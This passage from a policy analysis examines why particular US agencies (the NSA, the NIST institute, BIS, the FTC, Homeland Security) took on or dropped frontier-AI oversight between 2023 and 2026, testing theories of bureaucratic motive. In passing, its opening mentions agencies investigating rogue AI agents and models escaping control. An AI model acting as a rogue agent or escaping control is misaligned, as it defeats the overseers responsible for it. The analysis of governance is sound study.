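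The FTC is harder for Halperin to explain. He would expect established agencies to leave loss of control alone because it is central to none of them, yet the FTC began investigating rogue AI agents and treated the matter as more urgent after the attack on Hugging Face. Maor can explain this easily. A defender of Halperin could say that the FTC stayed within its core mission by treating rogue agents as a consumer protection problem, just as CISA and the NSA did by treating escaping models as a breach of computer security. This seems a good description of what happened, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because agencies can describe almost any new danger in familiar terms.

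### The NSA as the risk changed

Comparing one agency with itself over time avoids many of these problems. The NSA and Homeland Security differ in size, legal powers, secrecy and staff, and any of these differences might explain why one took on a task and the other did not. The NSA had the same core mission in 2026 as in 2023, while the danger from frontier models changed a great deal.

| Date | The danger at the time | The NSA's role | Who acted |
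|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Enemies might steal AI systems or tamper with them | Advice on protecting them | The NSA |
| October 2024 | Leading models solved about a third of a set of public hacking challenges | Classified tests of hacking ability | Biden |
| June 2026 | Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws | Deciding which models cross a hacking threshold | Trump |
| Autumn 2026 | Unreleased models helped to find weaknesses in encryption | Reportedly asking companies to pause research | The NSA |

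The strongest evidence for the core mission theory is that the agency's role grew as frontier risk became more visibly a hacking risk. The last row supports the theory especially well, because code-breaking was where the agency reportedly went beyond its published instructions. Wilson's theory also fits, since the 2026 order gave the final decision to the NSA's director. Niskanen's theory can't be checked because the agency's spending on this work is secret.

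The President changed during the same period, so Trump's preferences might explain the growth just as well, but two facts weaken that explanation. Biden had already chosen the NSA for classified cyber tests in 2024, which suggests that presidents with different views of AI saw the same advantages in the agency. The Brennan Center reports a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025. If the White House had chosen agencies only for their loyalty, the NSA would have been a surprising choice a year later, unless Trump's officials trusted the new leaders much more than the old ones.

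The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the administration had summoned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers and told them that the government would review new models for biological misuse. It isn't clear which agency would do this, but the choice would further test the theories. If the NSA does the reviews, its larger role reflects the White House's general confidence in it more than its knowledge of hacking. If specialists at the NIST institute, the Energy Department or the health agencies do them, the core mission explanation becomes stronger.

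### What politicians explain

The dates are the best argument for the rival account. Raimondo announced the institute two days after Biden signed the 2023 executive order. Homeland Security dismissed its board's members on the day Trump took office and abolished the board 46 days later, along with bodies that had nothing to do with AI. On the new administration's 113th day, BIS announced that it would drop the export framework. Lutnick changed the institute's name and stated purpose 134 days after the inauguration.

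No theory about what officials want would predict those dates. The institute's staff had no obvious new reason in June 2025 to drop autonomous models from their list of tasks, and Homeland Security's board was no less expert in March than in December. Different people were now giving the orders. Tech Policy Press grouped Lutnick's announcement with other measures that suited the technology industry, including orders to speed up the adoption of AI and a Republican attempt to halt state AI laws. If that reading is right, the industry influenced the politicians, who then directed the agency, and the preferences of NIST's officials mattered little.

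The rival account also explains why BIS and a new board both lost their AI work within a few months of the inauguration, even though BIS was an old bureau with strong legal powers and the board had none.

This theory is worse at explaining the few efforts that no order required. The State Department's study is one, though the bureau only paid for it. The NNSA's help with Anthropic's classifier is a better counterexample.

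Raimondo's conduct is harder to assign to either side. In its announcement, the Commerce Department credits her with helping to secure voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, three months before the executive order. She was therefore interested in frontier developers before Biden gave the department its tasks. But Biden had appointed her, and she joined him at the White House to announce the commitments, so the commitments show that she and Biden wanted the same thing.

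### Who writes a president's orders

Supporters of the agency theories can reply that even if presidents decide who does the work, they choose agencies that already have the skills and want the job. For his book *By Executive Order*, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige studied a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 executive orders issued between 1937 and 2004, according to *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, a review by the law professor Christopher Walker in Notice & Comment. Departments and agencies did most of the drafting for about six in ten of the sampled orders, and between 44 and 49 per cent came almost entirely from outside the President's own office.

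Rudalevige also found 237 proposed orders that no president issued. The most common reason, in 37.1 per cent of cases (about 88 orders), was opposition from within the bureaucracy. Agencies can therefore stop whole orders as well as shape the ones presidents sign.

Several AI assignments fit this reply. The NSA had opened its AI Security Center a year before Biden told it to use the centre for classified tests. The NIST institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before he put it in charge of voluntary testing. In both cases the President expanded work the agency had already begun. The reply works less well for Homeland Security's board and for the institute's creation, which NIST is not known to have sought.

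The figure of six in ten may not hold for the AI orders, because the sample ends in 2004 and includes orders on every subject. The 2023 order was also a major presidential initiative, and Kelly's account of her work at the White House suggests that the President's staff drove much of it. An agency may also draft an order without wanting its contents, since its lawyers may offer to write the text to make an unwelcome task easier.

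Walker also discusses the legal scholar Tara Leigh Grove's interviews with White House officials from four administrations, including Trump's first. Grove concluded that presidents usually do not get involved until a final draft is ready to sign. Trump's late decision not to sign the cyber order in May 2026 is consistent with this. He made the final decision, but departments and aides had already narrowed his options.

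### Research on agencies and AI

Published research on US agencies and AI has focused more on whether agencies can carry out their tasks than on whether they want those tasks. Lawrence and colleagues checked 45 requirements in two executive orders from Trump's first term and a 2020 law. They could confirm from public information that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 per cent. About 18 months after the deadline, only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish plans for regulating AI had done so. Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions.

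Their explanation, a shortage of staff, competes with all the theories about motive. An agency that stays away from frontier risk may have nobody able to work on it, in which case its absence is not evidence about its core mission or its fear of controversy. The shortage has continued. Defense One (2026) reported that the Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent for the government, had brought in just 10 employees by late May.

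Still, the plans of 2022 would have been a poor guide to what followed. The Department of Health and Human Services produced the most thorough one, listing 11 laws that let it regulate AI and four actions it intended to take, but it has had only a supporting role in testing frontier models. The Commerce Department, which published no plan, became the main tester. It hired the necessary experts only after the President and the Secretary decided that it should have an institute, so capacity was partly a result of political choice.

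Clear instructions also seem to have helped. In July 2024 Kelly told CSIS that agencies had not missed any deadlines in Biden's order. She had helped write the order, so she was not a neutral witness. But Lawrence and colleagues had found that, in the earlier orders too, agencies were more likely to complete tasks with a deadline and a specific product. Biden's section on frontier models consisted largely of such tasks. This supports the rival account, since it suggests that agencies that look reluctant may just have received vague orders.

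*Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) examines whether agencies issued a final rule in response to each of 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Agencies with more legal protection from the President responded less to orders that the White House had written without them. Agencies were more likely to respond when an order gave a specific instruction and when they had the capacity to carry it out.

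Based on these findings, BIS should have finalized its reporting rule, but it never did. It belonged to a department under the President's direct control, the order specified exactly what Commerce should collect, and the bureau had long experience with surveys. It published a proposal 317 days after the order was issued and 131 days before Trump revoked the order. A study that counts only final rules would conclude that BIS failed to respond, even though the bureau had surveyed developers and drafted a detailed scheme.

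The FTC under Biden fits the research better. The law protected it from the President, the order could only encourage it to act, and it took no visible action on frontier risk as a result. By 2026 that protection was weaker in practice, so the investigation of rogue agents is a less clear example of an agency acting independently.

*Mapping the Rise of Bureaucratic AI Governance*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, examines how ideology, authority and capacity shape federal rules on AI. Ideology is a useful addition, given how much changed in January 2025. But rules are a small part of the record on frontier models, because agencies have relied mainly on voluntary tests, advice and contracts. A study of rules alone would therefore miss most of what the NIST institute, the NNSA and the NSA have done.

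### Limits of the test

About a dozen agencies and offices are too few to choose confidently among six or seven theories. Suppose, for illustration, that Halperin's and Carpenter's theories both give an 80 per cent chance that the NSA will test models for hacking. Seeing the NSA do so would not change the odds between the two theories. An event twice as likely under one theory as under the other would double the odds in favour of the first, and three independent events of that kind would multiply the odds by eight.

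The events here are mostly not independent. The change of President in January 2025 led to the end of the reporting rule, the closure of the advisory board and the new purpose of the institute. Because all three followed from the same election, they are closer to one success than three for the theory that politicians decide. The presidency has changed hands only once since frontier models became a matter of policy.

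The choice of agencies may also make Wilson's theory look weaker than it should. The record consists mainly of agencies that did something about AI or were ordered to. It is mostly missing those that considered frontier risk and quietly left it alone, which are the agencies his theory is about.

Some of the theories are also loose enough to fit almost any result. An analyst can say that an agency took a task to protect its core mission, or declined it because it fell outside that mission. The analyst can also say that the agency avoided or started a dispute to defend its autonomy. Stating predictions in advance reduces this problem, but not when the person stating them already knows what happened. The best remedy would be to test the same predictions on future events, such as which agency takes charge of reviewing models for biological misuse.

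The most useful evidence about motives is still not public. In the published budget requests, an agency that wanted $100 million for testing but was overruled internally looks the same as one that wanted nothing. Rudalevige found the unissued orders he studied, and the objections that stopped many of them, in the archives of the White House budget office. The equivalent files on AI would show whether NIST's leaders asked for the institute, whether the Pentagon turned down a role in testing, and whether the NSA campaigned for the powers it received in 2026.
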